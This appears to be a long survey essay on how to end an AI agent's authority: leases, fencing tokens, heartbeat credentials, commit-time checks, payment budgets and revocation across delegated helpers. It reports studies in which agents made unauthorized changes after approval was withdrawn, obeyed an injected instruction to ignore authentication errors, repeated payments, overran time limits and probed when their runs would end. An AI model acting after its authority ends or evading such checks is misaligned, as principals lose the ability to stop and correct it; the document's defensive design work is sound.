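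*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models on 18 tasks in which an agent read data, prepared a change and wrote it to a local service. The agent's instructions allowed the change only while its approval and the conditions behind that approval still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the experiment withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Depending on the run, the agent got no signal, received a notice, or could check a status tool. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed its task with an unauthorized change.

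| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The figures for Fable exclude runs in which its provider refused a request. In 22 of the 36 cases without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change, so those cases don't measure its willingness to obey. In the other 14, it could have found out by reading the data again, and every model still went ahead more than half the time. A prompt notice almost solved the problem for three of the models. But an agent that has lost contact with its grantor, which is the situation leases are meant to handle, will not receive a notice.

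LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves a call. It then runs the call without returning to the model or checking whether anything has changed in the meantime. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts during such pauses in 23 runs, and all 28 waiting writes went through. With an added check outside the model, the same kinds of run produced 28 refusals.

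*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) likewise has deterministic code decide whether to accept a lease the model proposes. No lease can exceed what the user authorized. This guards against a confused or manipulated model. But if that code runs next to the agent, an approved call may still reach the outside service late, so the service needs its own check.

### A call that arrives at second 75

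Suppose agent A manages software releases under a 60-second lease with epoch 7. It loses contact with the grantor just after a renewal but can still reach other services. All clocks are accurate to 0.1%, so the grantor waits 60.12 seconds before giving the lease to agent B.

| Second | Event | Highest epoch on record at the deployment service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A renews its lease and then loses contact with the grantor. | 7 |
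| 60 | A's right to act ends. | 7 |
| 61 | The grantor gives B a lease with epoch 8. | 7 |
| 62 | B registers epoch 8 with the deployment service, then reads which version is running. | 8 |
| 75 | A's call to install version 2.3 arrives. The service rejects it because 7 is lower than 8. | 8 |
| 76 | A's email announcing version 2.3 reaches the email service, which checks neither epochs nor expiry times. The service sends it. | 8 |

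Customers received an email about a version that nobody installed. The grantor had ended A's authority over both the deployment service and the email service, but epoch 8 worked as a fencing token only at the deployment service.

The deployment service rejects A's call at second 75 only because B has registered epoch 8. If the principal had wanted to stop A without replacing it, nobody would have registered that epoch, and a service that compares only epochs would have accepted the call. This matters more for agents than for database leaders, because a principal may well want to stop an agent without having a successor in mind. The grantor could register epoch 8 itself without giving it to anyone. Alternatively, the deployment service could check an expiry time signed by the grantor. That works even if the grantor and the service can't reach each other, but it requires their clocks to agree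 closely.

A service can check both the expiry time, which stops A if no later epoch arrives, and the epoch, which stops A if the service's clock is slow. With epochs alone, the service would also have accepted a call from A at 61.5 seconds, but B would have seen the result when it read the running version.

### What carries over, and under what conditions

At the deployment service, A lost its authority even though nobody could contact it, and B could take over safely. If the service checks expiry times, the principal also knows the longest that A can keep acting. For example, if the principal decides at second 5 to stop A and tells the grantor to refuse further renewals, A can keep deploying only until second 60, plus the allowance for clock error. These guarantees hold whether A has crashed, is waiting for its model, or is following instructions that an attacker slipped into a web page.

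They do depend on every action passing through a checker that A cannot change. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, state this as a theorem about the limits of an agent's authority. For an action a in state S, they prove that

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

where Eff is the set of effects the action really has, Req is the set the checker takes it to request, P is the authority now in force, and B is the most the user ever allowed. The first step fails if a tool does more than the checker knows, for example if a "run tests" command also uploads files. The second fails if an action can go round the checker. The third fails if the agent can raise its own limit.

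The checker also needs current epochs or a reasonably accurate clock. A deployment service that restores an old backup might have epoch 7 on record again and accept A's call. *AID-Guard* (2026) requires an action to pass each later check even if it passed the earlier ones, and the last check compares epochs again at the point where the action takes effect.

Delegation can extend authority past the lease's time limit. Suppose A starts a helper agent at second 50 and gives it a token that lasts an hour. A's lease ends ten seconds later, but the helper can keep working for another 59 minutes and 50 seconds. The helper's authority must therefore expire no later than A's.

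*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that enforce this rule. An agent can create a narrower token for a helper without contacting the original issuer. In one example, the first token lasts an hour and covers a folder. Two minutes in, its holder creates a 30-minute token for a single report, so the second token expires 28 minutes before the first. A service can verify the whole chain offline with the original issuer's public key. The June 2026 version of the draft also limits how many times agents can pass authority on. The draft is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard.

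A service that relies only on such a chain will accept the helper's token until it expires, even if the principal has since withdrawn the first token. *DelegateGuard* (2026) prevents this by requiring every grant in the chain to be active when the agent acts, but the checker then needs up-to-date information about every grant.

A time limit also does not detect a change in the agent itself. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that is allowed to diagnose a failed test and then moves on to deployment, or replaces a local tool with one that uses the network. They propose that each grant should list the kinds of change under which it remains valid. Any other change would suspend the grant, even if the agent's next action was within the grant's old limits.

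### Authority that depends on a parent's heartbeat

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) addresses the case where an operator shuts down an agent but its helpers keep running. In the paper's example, a coding agent starts 50 helpers with one-hour tokens and then begins to introduce security flaws. The operator stops the agent, but the helpers keep changing and deploying code until their tokens expire. Sending each helper a stop command would not stop any that were out of reach.

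Under Deochake's protocol, a helper can act only if it presents recent proof that its parent was running:

1. **Setup.** The parent derives a signing key for each child and issues a credential that ties the child to the parent's own heartbeat key. Services store the parent's public heartbeat key in advance.
2. **Heartbeat.** Time is divided into slots, ten seconds long by default. In each slot, the parent signs a message containing the slot number and sends it to its children.
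3. **Request.** A service sends the child a random challenge. The child signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat.
4. **Verification.** The service compares the heartbeat's slot number with its own clock and rejects the request if the heartbeat is more than three slots old. It also verifies both signatures and the tie between parent and child.

(Deochake calls the slots epochs, but they number periods of time and not periods of ownership.)

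The service needs only its clock and the stored key, so it can make the decision while cut off from everyone except the child. If W_max is the greatest permitted age of a heartbeat, Δh the length of a slot and ε the greatest clock error, a child's authority outlasts its parent by at most

W_max + Δh + ε

With the default settings, this is 30 + 10 seconds, plus clock error. Suppose the parent sends a heartbeat at the start of slot 100 and then stops. The service accepts that heartbeat in slots 100 through 103, which last 40 seconds in total. If the parent instead stops just before slot 101, only about 30 seconds remain.

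Each heartbeat acts as a short lease extension for all the children at once, like the multicast extensions that Gray and Cheriton proposed for commonly used files. Deochake points out that the signal travels in an unusual direction. A Chubby client contacts the master to keep its own session alive, whereas here the parent's signal keeps the children's authority alive, and a third party checks it. The child's credential can last 24 hours because the heartbeat limits its use. Volume leases for web pages also combined a long right with a short one.

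### How quickly did the helpers stop?

In one test, Deochake killed the parent of five GPT-4o-mini agents while they were making continuous tool calls. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that, which was within the test's 20-second bound.

The agents made about four calls per second in both cases. At that rate, the default 40-second window would allow about 160 calls, so an agent may still do a lot of damage within a known time limit.

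In another test, an agent received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep working. With safeguards only in the agent's own software, it made 20 successful calls after its authority had ended. With heartbeats, the agent again obeyed the instruction, but services refused all ten calls it attempted.

Deochake also tested a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents. After the top agent stopped, the other 48 all lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second bound. The published verification steps cover only one parent, but the number of signatures to verify grows with the number of levels, so a service can presumably reject an agent once any ancestor's heartbeat is too old, without waiting for each level to time out in turn. A smaller test with three levels took 8.16 seconds, which Deochake counts as a pass although it is slightly over the 8-second bound before any allowance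 for clock error.

The abstract reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth 2.0, the usual system for such tokens, based on comparing 40 seconds with an hour. Against a five-minute certificate, the improvement would be 7.5-fold. An ordinary token that lasted 40 seconds would match the heartbeat's time limit, but each child would have to keep fetching new tokens from the issuer. Verifying signatures and producing heartbeats added only 0.71% to the total time of five typical agent tasks.

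### What the heartbeat scheme assumes

The guarantee holds only if clock error is bounded and the parent's heartbeat key stays secret. A service whose clock was 30 seconds slow accepted a dead parent's heartbeat for 70 seconds. An attacker who steals the key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, so services have to receive a message telling them to stop trusting the key. Deochake therefore assumes that parents keep the key in secure hardware. The scheme also does not detect misconduct, so somebody still has to notice it and stop the parent.

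Child agents also lose access, after about 40 seconds, if their parent is still running but its heartbeats can't reach them. In a simulation where the network dropped 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Deochake suggests giving children a few heartbeats in advance to reduce such refusals, but a child could use them after its parent had stopped. Three spare heartbeats would extend the child's access by about 30 seconds, unless services received a message that the parent's key had changed.

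A parent is supposed to be able to cut off one child by no longer sending it heartbeats. However, the heartbeat contains only the parent's key and the slot number, so every child gets the same one. An excluded child that got a copy from a sibling would pass all the published checks. Removing one child reliably would require either a heartbeat that names the children it covers or a list of excluded children for services to use.

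### Checking authority when the action takes effect

A recent heartbeat shows that the parent was running, but not that the principal still approves a particular deployment. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that prepares a release and loses its only approval before installing the release. The software and its destination have not changed, so a conditional write based on their version numbers succeeds, and the deployment works as intended but without authorization.

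Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization. The service checks the approval in the same atomic step that makes the change permanent, so nobody can revoke the approval between the check and the change. The approval must cover the exact action, and the facts it was based on must still hold. Any earlier steps it required must be complete, and the branch of work that produced the request must still be active.

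All this evidence has to belong to one approval. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still active and version 8 is current, so a service that checked those facts separately would allow the change even though no active approval covers version 8.

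The problem occurs in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. In five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it, as when someone rewrote a script after a user had approved it. In the other 12, nothing changed after the approval, but the product did something the approval had never covered. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection does not show how common such flaws are across agents.

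In a coding test, agents fixed bugs in a software library and published the result. Permission to publish to the live system was withdrawn after the agent had read the approval. When the release service checked only version numbers, agents using GPT, Fable and Sonnet published all 12 unauthorized releases. When the service also checked the approval at the moment of publication, it blocked all 12. In 11 of those blocked cases, the agent then followed its instructions and published to a test system for which it had separate permission.

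The unauthorized releases passed their software tests, so measuring task success would not have revealed the problem. In every run of three tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, four of the five models also made changes after losing permission, and the official scoring still gave them full credit.

### When approvals and resources are on different machines

If one service stores both the approval and the data to be changed, a single database transaction can check the approval and make the change. If separate services store them, an approval that the resource has just read may no longer be valid. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a single-use reservation, which the approval service issues for one exact action and the resource uses up in the same step as the change.

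The reservation is a short lease, so it can remain valid after the principal withdraws approval. If its term is τ and every clock is within ε of a common time, it can last for up to τ + 2ε after it is issued. A shorter term reduces the possible delay between withdrawal and expiry but makes the reservation more likely to expire unused. In Santos-Grueiro's tests on cloud servers, with 16 processes working on separate targets, about 96% of actions finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, and at least 99.7% within 300 milliseconds. The delay can therefore be far shorter than the 60 seconds in the release example, at least when both services are close together and working. Santos-Grueiro did not test servers in different regions or long outages.

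CommitGate, the software that performs these checks, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check compared with simpler code that applied the same rules. The complete process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. Machine-checked proofs show that the model permits no unauthorized change if every protected action goes through the checking service and the service's rules include every relevant fact.

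### Limiting how often an agent uses an approval

Even a current approval can permit too much if the agent uses it twice. Suppose a user confirms one $500 transfer. The agent makes the transfer with a single-use token, but the reply gets lost, so the agent requests another token. The issuer has a record that the old token is gone but not that the transfer went through, so it issues a new one. The agent then repeats the transfer, and the user pays $1,000 in total.

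In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents repeat a request in this way. They tested 282 high-risk actions on three model families, running each action three times per family for each of four kinds of uncertain outcome. In 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement and 46% after a timeout.

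Their system, CapLease, attaches the limit to the user's confirmation instead of to a token. A permanent record stores the exact action, the confirmation, the number of permitted uses and an expiry time. Each use goes through three stages:

1. **Issued.** The system creates the record, or returns the existing one if the agent asks again under the same confirmation.
2. **Prepared.** Just before the call, the system checks the expiry time and reserves one use in an atomic step. Two copies of the agent cannot both reserve the last use.
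3. **Committed.** The outside service returns a receipt, and the system marks the use as complete.

An agent that delegates the action may give the helper a smaller scope, a smaller budget or an earlier expiry time. The helper's budget comes out of the delegating agent's budget, so the two agents cannot each spend the full amount.

CapLease had no failures in any of 11 groups of tests with 282 actions each. The tests covered repeated requests, competing copies, delegation, crashes and revocation. Xu and colleagues also stopped and restarted its processes under 12,000 schedules without causing a duplicate action. The full sequence took 0.92 milliseconds on average. An ordinary server-side record with the same rules did just as well, which suggests that the protection comes from the permanent record rather than the form of the token.

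The results depend on correct information about the tools. When Xu and colleagues mislabelled tools that change data as read-only, the system allowed 97% of the unsafe test cases. The system must also recognize when two differently written requests are for the same action. With rules written for each tool, the share of these matches it missed fell from 13.9% to 0.9%. To prevent duplicates after a crash, the outside service must recognize a repeated request and return the earlier result.

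The three schemes differ in how long an agent can act after the principal withdraws its authority:

| Scheme | What the service or its checker requires | How long authority can last after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat credentials | A recent signal from the parent | About 40 seconds by default, plus clock error |
| CapLease | An unused permission for the exact action | No time if the use is not yet prepared, but a prepared use can still go ahead |
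| Commit-time authorization, one service | A current approval for the exact action | No time |
| Commit-time authorization, separate services | An unexpired reservation for the exact action | Until the reservation expires, plus clock error |

CapLease lets a prepared use go ahead because its record and the outside service cannot share one transaction. After a crash, the system cannot determine whether the service received the call, so it resends the call even if the principal has since tried to revoke it.

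## What can still take effect after an AI agent's lease ends?

When an agent's lease expires, a service that checks leases refuses the agent's new requests but does not cancel those it has already accepted. Suppose that two seconds before its lease expires, an agent asks an email service to send a message to 2,000 customers at nine the next morning. The service finds the lease valid and queues the message. The message goes out at nine, although the agent has had no authority for hours and may no longer be running.

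*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that authority under a grant has ended only when the system authorizes no new requests under it and no previously authorized request can still have an effect that the application would reject. The effect frontier is the last point at which anyone can prevent an effect. For the email, this is the moment before the service sends it.

The second condition depends on what the principal wants. A principal might be content for an invoice approved yesterday to go out today, but not for a software release to go ahead after they have withdrawn permission for it.

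### What an agent can leave behind

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses "carrier" to mean anything that can preserve an agent's authority or pass it on. The table lists the main kinds.

| What the agent leaves | What can happen after the lease ends | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A queued job | Another program takes the job from the queue and runs it. | A check of the agent's authority just before the job runs |
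| A scheduled trigger | It starts a new job every night, or whenever a certain event occurs. | Disabling the trigger and checking any jobs it has already started |
| A credential issued to a helper agent | The helper keeps working until the credential expires. | An expiry time no later than the agent's own |
| A reservation, such as a hold on money or stock | Another program turns the hold into a purchase. | A check when the hold becomes a purchase |
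| A call that got no reply | The call may have taken effect already, may do so later, or may never do so. | Asking the service what became of the call |

A heartbeat-bound credential would cut off the helper soon after its parent stopped, but any job the helper had already queued could still run.

### Late effects in three widely used systems

Santos-Grueiro produced late effects in systems that were working as documented. Each test paused a piece of work after the system had authorized it, then withdrew the permission or cleared the queue. Once the system showed that the change was complete, the test let the work continue.

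- **Kafka** passes streams of messages between programs. Every server had applied the deletion of a program's permission to write, but a write authorized earlier still added its message in all 10 trials.
- **Kubernetes** stored a new configuration record in all 30 trials, although the user had lost permission to create it after the request passed the permission check.
- **NATS**, another messaging system, reported after a purge that it had no stored or pending messages. A program that had received a message before the purge still published its result in all 30 trials.

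The deliberate pauses explain the perfect scores, so the tests show that these failures are possible but not how often they happen.

Each system needed a different repair. Kubernetes needed a second permission check just before storage. For NATS, the purge had to wait for programs that had already received messages. For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro built a gate that blocks new writes under the old permission, lets earlier ones finish, and only then reports to the principal that the revocation is complete. With these repairs, the same number of trials produced no forbidden effects, and all permitted work still finished.

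An agent's tools may not offer the control needed to prevent a late effect. For example, a reviewer may approve a pull request on GitHub, and someone may then add to it before an agent merges it. GitHub's own API lets the caller specify the approved version and refuses the merge if the latest version is different. The GitHub tool for agents that Santos-Grueiro tested had no such option, and in a trial run it merged a version nobody had approved. A wider audit covered 20 operations, checking for each whether one safety control in the service's own API carried over to a tool. The tools preserved 11 of the controls, weakened two, omitted two, and moved five to a different point in the process.

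### Three payments from a grant of two

A call with no reply causes a particular problem when the agent has a budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a principal authorizes two payments and a coordinator assigns one to worker A and the other to worker B.

| Step | Event | Payments the coordinator thinks are left | Payments made |
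|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coordinator assigns one payment to each worker. | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | B makes its payment. | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A sends a payment request and gets no reply. | 0 | 1, as far as anyone can tell |
| 4 | After a timeout, the coordinator assumes that A is dead, takes back its unit and gives it to B. | 1 | 1, as far as anyone can tell |
| 5 | B makes another payment. | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | A's original payment goes through. | 0 | 3 |

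The coordinator never assigned more than two units at a time, but the principal has paid three times.

In the fourth step, the coordinator treated A's unit like a lock whose lease had expired. That works for a lock because using a lock does not consume it. But a payment consumes part or all of an allowance, so whether any is left for B depends on whether A's payment went through. The main advantage of a lease is that the grantor can recover a right without learning what happened to the holder, and this advantage does not extend to a budget.

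A longer timeout would not help, because a missing reply never proves that the payment failed. Giving each payment request its own ID does not help either. The payment service can then recognize a repeat of A's request, but B's second payment is a new request with a different ID.

### Keeping an uncertain payment charged

Zhu and Wang prevent the third payment by counting a payment as money spent until there is proof that it did not happen. Every unit of the budget is always in exactly one of six states, so that

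available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + forfeited = issued

Units in transit are on their way from one agent to another. The other states follow the course of a payment:

1. **Reserve.** Before a worker pays, its ledger sets aside the most that the payment could cost.
2. **Quarantine.** The ledger moves this amount into quarantine and saves the change to disk before the request can leave.
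3. **Send.** The request passes through a gateway in front of the payment service. The gateway rejects new requests from old epochs and accepts each request only once.
4. **Settle.** If the gateway returns a signed receipt, the actual cost becomes spent and the rest becomes available again.

The full amount becomes available again only if the gateway proves that it never accepted the request and has installed a fence that makes it reject the request in future. A fence alone is not enough, because a payment that the gateway accepted earlier can still go through. An administrator can also give up on an uncertain payment and permanently mark its budget as forfeited. A timeout, a dead worker or an expired lease does not release any of the budget.

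In the example, A's unit would stay in quarantine at the fourth step, so B would have nothing left to spend. If A's payment then went through, the total would be two.

The drawback is that some of the budget may be unusable. If A's request never reached the payment service, the principal has made only one payment, but nobody can use the second unit until the gateway provides proof. A crash just after the second stage has the same effect, even though no request was sent. With a $500 budget and a $200 purchase in doubt, the agents can spend only $300 more.

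How long an uncertain payment stays charged depends on the service. A service that can look up and block a request can resolve the uncertainty once it is reachable. If a service only issues receipts, the payment may stay charged permanently. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger keeps its own accounts consistent but can't guarantee a limit on actual spending.

Workers also have to receive their shares of the budget before they lose contact with one another. Suppose a partition separates workers A and B when only one unit is left and neither owns it. If each must be able to spend the unit whenever the other does not, each has to approve any payment request it gets, since it can't tell what the other is doing. If both get a request, both will pay. Assigning the unit to A in advance prevents this, but B must then refuse payments during the partition even if A never uses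 the unit.

CapLease also permanently records each permitted use, even when its outcome is uncertain. Zhu and Wang's scheme adds rules for moving a budget among agents that may lose contact.

The tests ran a small version of it in ten cases, with the ledger and the gateway as separate programs, and killed programs nine times, at points such as just before or after a change reached the disk. A separately written checker found no violations in these cases, and it caught a deliberately faulty version that gave refunds after a timeout. The tests did not involve a real payment service or transfers between ledgers.

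### How can a principal tell that nothing more will happen?

A budget ledger shows which payments are still uncertain, but a principal who stops an agent may also need to know about its queued jobs, triggers and helpers. Zhu and Wang propose a test for this, called root-scoped authorization quiescence. The root is the original grant that gives the agent and its helpers their authority. It is quiescent when no service covered by the test will accept another action under that grant, and a record shows how each action or message still outstanding at the shutdown was resolved.

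Suppose a principal wants to stop a release agent that works under epoch 7:

1. **Retire the epoch.** The system that records grants moves to epoch 8. From then on, nobody can use epoch 7 to create a helper or extend a permission. The system also fixes the list of services to check and the messages still in transit between them. Zhu and Wang call this step the root cut.
2. **Fence each service.** Every service that can act for the agent starts to reject requests from epoch 7. Until a service has its fence, it may still accept them, and it must then produce a receipt for each one.
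3. **Account for messages.** Each message on the list has its own ID. Its recipient must have accepted it as part of a known job, a fence must have rejected it, or it must have expired under an enforced deadline.
4. **Combine the evidence.** A verifier checks that the records from all the services are complete and refer to the same shutdown.

The third step is necessary because every service can correctly report that it has no work left while a job is still on its way. A queue might report that it is empty just after sending a job to the deployment service, which might report that it has no jobs just before that job arrives. Comparing the number of messages sent and received is also unreliable, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

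The verifier returns "quiescent" only if the evidence is complete, and "not quiescent" if it finds something that can still act, such as an open job. If evidence is missing or contradictory, it returns "indeterminate", which does not become "quiescent" just because time has passed.

For example, suppose the release agent also placed orders on a supplier's website. The deployment and email services have installed fences and accounted for all their jobs, but the supplier has no way to list or block pending orders. The answer is indeterminate, even if there are probably no orders waiting, because the evidence would look the same if there were one. A verifier that answered "quiescent" would sometimes be wrong. For outside services that give their customers little control, the answer may remain indeterminate forever.

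If the service never receives the message to install a fence, an expiry time that it checks can help with the second step. Zhu and Wang count expiry as evidence only if clock error has a known limit, and any work derived from the lease still has to be accounted for.

### What the small test suite showed

A cancellation is often only a request, and stop commands in agent frameworks do not always end work that is already running. In seven of Zhu and Wang's 17 test cases, an action arrived after a shutdown had begun. In the runs that compared cancellation, a cut and fences, a worker program scheduled an action, then received a cancellation and acknowledged it before the action reached the service.

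| Measures in place | Runs | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and a root cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, a root cut and fences | 2 | Rejected in both |
| A root cut and a fence, followed by a restart | 1 | Rejected |
| A root cut and a fence, with a second program that had loaded its data before the cut | 1 | Rejected |

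The root cut alone did not stop the late action because the worker had scheduled it before the cut and needed no new permission. The fence stopped it because the service checked the fence when the action arrived. In two other cases, where a fence was missing or a service could not be inspected, the verifier correctly returned "indeterminate".

All 17 cases ended as expected, but the "service" was a program on the same machine and the actions were harmless records. The suite shows that Zhu and Wang's software follows their rules in these cases, but not that real services can supply the receipts and message records the method needs.

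### When two principals authorize the same agent

Stopping an agent and everything below it can also stop work that somebody else has authorized. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent, working for different principals, have each authorized a records agent to look up customer details. If the scheduling agent withdraws its permission and the system revokes the whole branch below that permission, the records agent and its own helper both stop, and the billing agent loses a service it was still entitled to use.

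Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking only the one delegation and then finding out which agents have no authority left. Let G be the network of delegations, and let reach(G) be the set of agents that can trace their authority back to an original grant. Withdrawing delegation e should stop exactly the agents in

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

that is, those that had authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. In the example, this set is empty, because the records agent and its helper can still trace their authority through the billing agent.

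If both permissions end at the same time, the system has to remove both before it works out which agents are affected. Removing either one alone stops no agent, so a system that calculated the two results separately and combined them would let the records agent continue with no authority. In tests on randomly generated networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 500 runs of agent workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents. In 320 cases, a shared agent lost one permission but still had another. Revoking the whole branch always stopped that agent, while revoking the single delegation always left it running. Both results follow from the definitions, so it matters more how often agents are shared. Sharing occurred in 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input, but Liu and colleagues had designed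 these themselves. They also collected open-source LangGraph applications, and 8 of the 18 networks they could analyse had a component with more than one parent.

Their rule assumes that either permission is enough by itself. If a payment needs approval from two managers, the agent must stop when either withdraws approval. Systems with other requirements, such as two approvals out of three, need yet another rule.

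Even when the records agent is allowed to keep running, it may have to stop some of its work. Suppose it has queued a change to a customer's appointment for the scheduling agent, and the billing agent's permission covers only invoices. The records agent can continue the invoice work, but the appointment change has lost its only authorization. Liu and colleagues' rule determines which agents still have authority but does not cover work already queued.

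Zhu and Wang's method covers such work because it records which grant each job is using. A job can move to another grant only if that grant is current and sufficient for the job on its own. The system must make the change in a single step, without altering the job or widening its effects. Without this rule, work that the scheduling agent had started could continue just because the billing agent also trusted the records agent.

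### Payments, disclosures and physical acts

No lease protocol can reverse a payment, take back information someone has read, or undo a physical act such as opening a valve. A fence has no effect on anything that happened before it was installed.

The principal can sometimes make up for the damage. In the three-payment example, the principal could ask for one payment back, but a refund is a new transaction that can fail or cost money. Zhu and Wang still count the third payment as a breach of the limit, and Santos-Grueiro holds that later compensation does not erase a violation. The refund also needs its own authority, so if the agent that made the payment has lost its lease, the principal has to authorize someone else to recover the money.

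## What does a renewed lease show about the agent and the person it acts for?

Ending an agent's lease can leave queued jobs and payments whose status is uncertain, but a lease may also fail to end when it should. The agent may ignore the expiry time, or a program may keep renewing the lease after the person the agent acts for has changed their mind, left the company or died. The designers of lease protocols assumed that holders would follow the rules, and a renewal doesn't show why the holder still wants the lease.

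### Which guarantees depend on the holder stopping itself?

Trencséni's system model for PaxosLease assumes that processes "are not Byzantine." The acceptors refuse to give the lease to anyone else during its term, but only the holder's own timer stops it from acting on the lease after the term ends. Gray and Cheriton also excluded certain Byzantine faults from their consistency claim. Such faults include honest mistakes as well as sabotage, so an agent that misreads its expiry time and carries on in good faith has violated the protocol just as much as one controlled by an attacker.

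| Guarantee | If the holder carries on after expiry |
|---|---|
| Nobody else gets a conflicting lease during the term | Still holds, because the grantor enforces it |
| Somebody else can get the lease after the term | Still holds |
| Only one party acts at a time | Fails, unless the protected resource rejects the old holder |
| No client uses an out-of-date cached copy | Fails for this holder, which reads its own memory without contacting anyone |
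| The resource rejects requests with old fencing tokens | Holds only if the holder cannot make up a newer token |

A fencing token is usually just a number, so a holder with token 33 could put 35 in its next request. The storage server would accept that request and then reject the rightful holder's request with token 34. If the holder is an agent, the grantor should sign each token, or the resource should check with the grantor that the token is genuine.

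A lease check can prevent an agent from doing damage after its lease ends if the principal gives it no standing access, only credentials that expire with the lease. One reason Burrows gives for keeping Chubby's locks advisory is that a faulty or malicious program has many chances to corrupt data when it holds no lock, so enforcing the locks would add little. That is true of a program that can write to the file at any time, but it does not carry over well to an agent whose access ends with its lease.

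### How well do agents keep time?

A language model has no internal clock, so it has to infer the time from its context, such as timestamps in tool output. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how well current agents do this. Three agents were given 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and asked to work on each for the full length of a set period, which ranged from one minute to 60 hours. Each agent did each task three times, with a different period each time, while a timer it could not access recorded how long it took.

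| Agent | Within 5% of the requested time | Stopped early | Ran late | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 times |

A leaseholder that runs late is unsafe because it keeps using a lease that has expired. A slow clock at the holder causes the same problem, while a fast clock only makes it stop early, which is safe. All three agents ran late in at least a third of their runs, although most of Astra's overruns were small. On the shortest request for each task, Fable ran late 79% of the time, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested. An agent that timed a five-minute lease this way would keep using it for nine minutes. The agents had instructions to fill a period rather than stop by a deadline, so the experiment tested their timekeeping, not whether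 they would obey a deadline.

A grantor also needs a known limit on the holder's timing error to work out how long to wait. It can't calculate a safe margin for an agent whose error is typically 18% and has no known maximum.

Agents are much worse at estimating how long their runs took when they lack time cues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents to estimate the duration of some of their finished runs on 23 of the tasks. With the whole session available, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the experimenters removed timestamps and other cues, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's by about 2.6. A tool that reported the elapsed time made the estimates almost exact.

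Earlier studies disagree about how much awareness of time models have. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that models have some, and that it varies with their size and reasoning ability. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that agents often fail to account for the time between conversation turns when deciding whether to use a tool. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested older models and found larger errors than in AgentTime. GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had run for ten minutes. An agent relying on that estimate would act as if a 60-second lease had 30 seconds left when it had expired nine minutes earlier.

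The software around the model should therefore time the lease and block the agent's calls when it ends, and the service should check again. The agent probably shouldn't choose the term either, because it would tend to hold authority for longer than it needed. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to forecast how long tasks would take, most forecasts were too high, and Sol's were about three times the actual time on average.

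A better clock does not help if the agent misreads what it may do, or if it knows its authority has ended but carries on because the task is unfinished. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, two of the five models often went ahead after a notice that their approval no longer held. An agent may also investigate its time limit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents, apparently from internal OpenAI runs, in which the agents used an outside "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end.

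### Automatic renewal

In Gray and Cheriton's file cache, a client can renew its leases before they expire so that its next read doesn't have to wait. Gray and Cheriton point out that an idle client then keeps requesting extensions for files nobody is using. The server receives the same requests from an idle client as from a busy one. Similarly, etcd's library can renew the lock of a stuck program, and a database leader can renew its lease while unable to write.

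In a file cache, an unneeded lease adds only a few messages and an occasional delay. An agent's lease, however, carries its principal's authority. A program that keeps a 60-second lease alive for a year renews it more than 500,000 times, and each renewal shows only that the program was running and could reach the grantor. The short lease term still allows quick recovery after a crash, but it does not limit how long the agent can keep acting for a principal who has gone.

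An agent whose lease is being renewed may not be working. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify from transcripts, the agent appeared to finish its task and then slept. If software had been renewing the agent's lease, the lease would have stayed in force and blocked anyone else who needed it.

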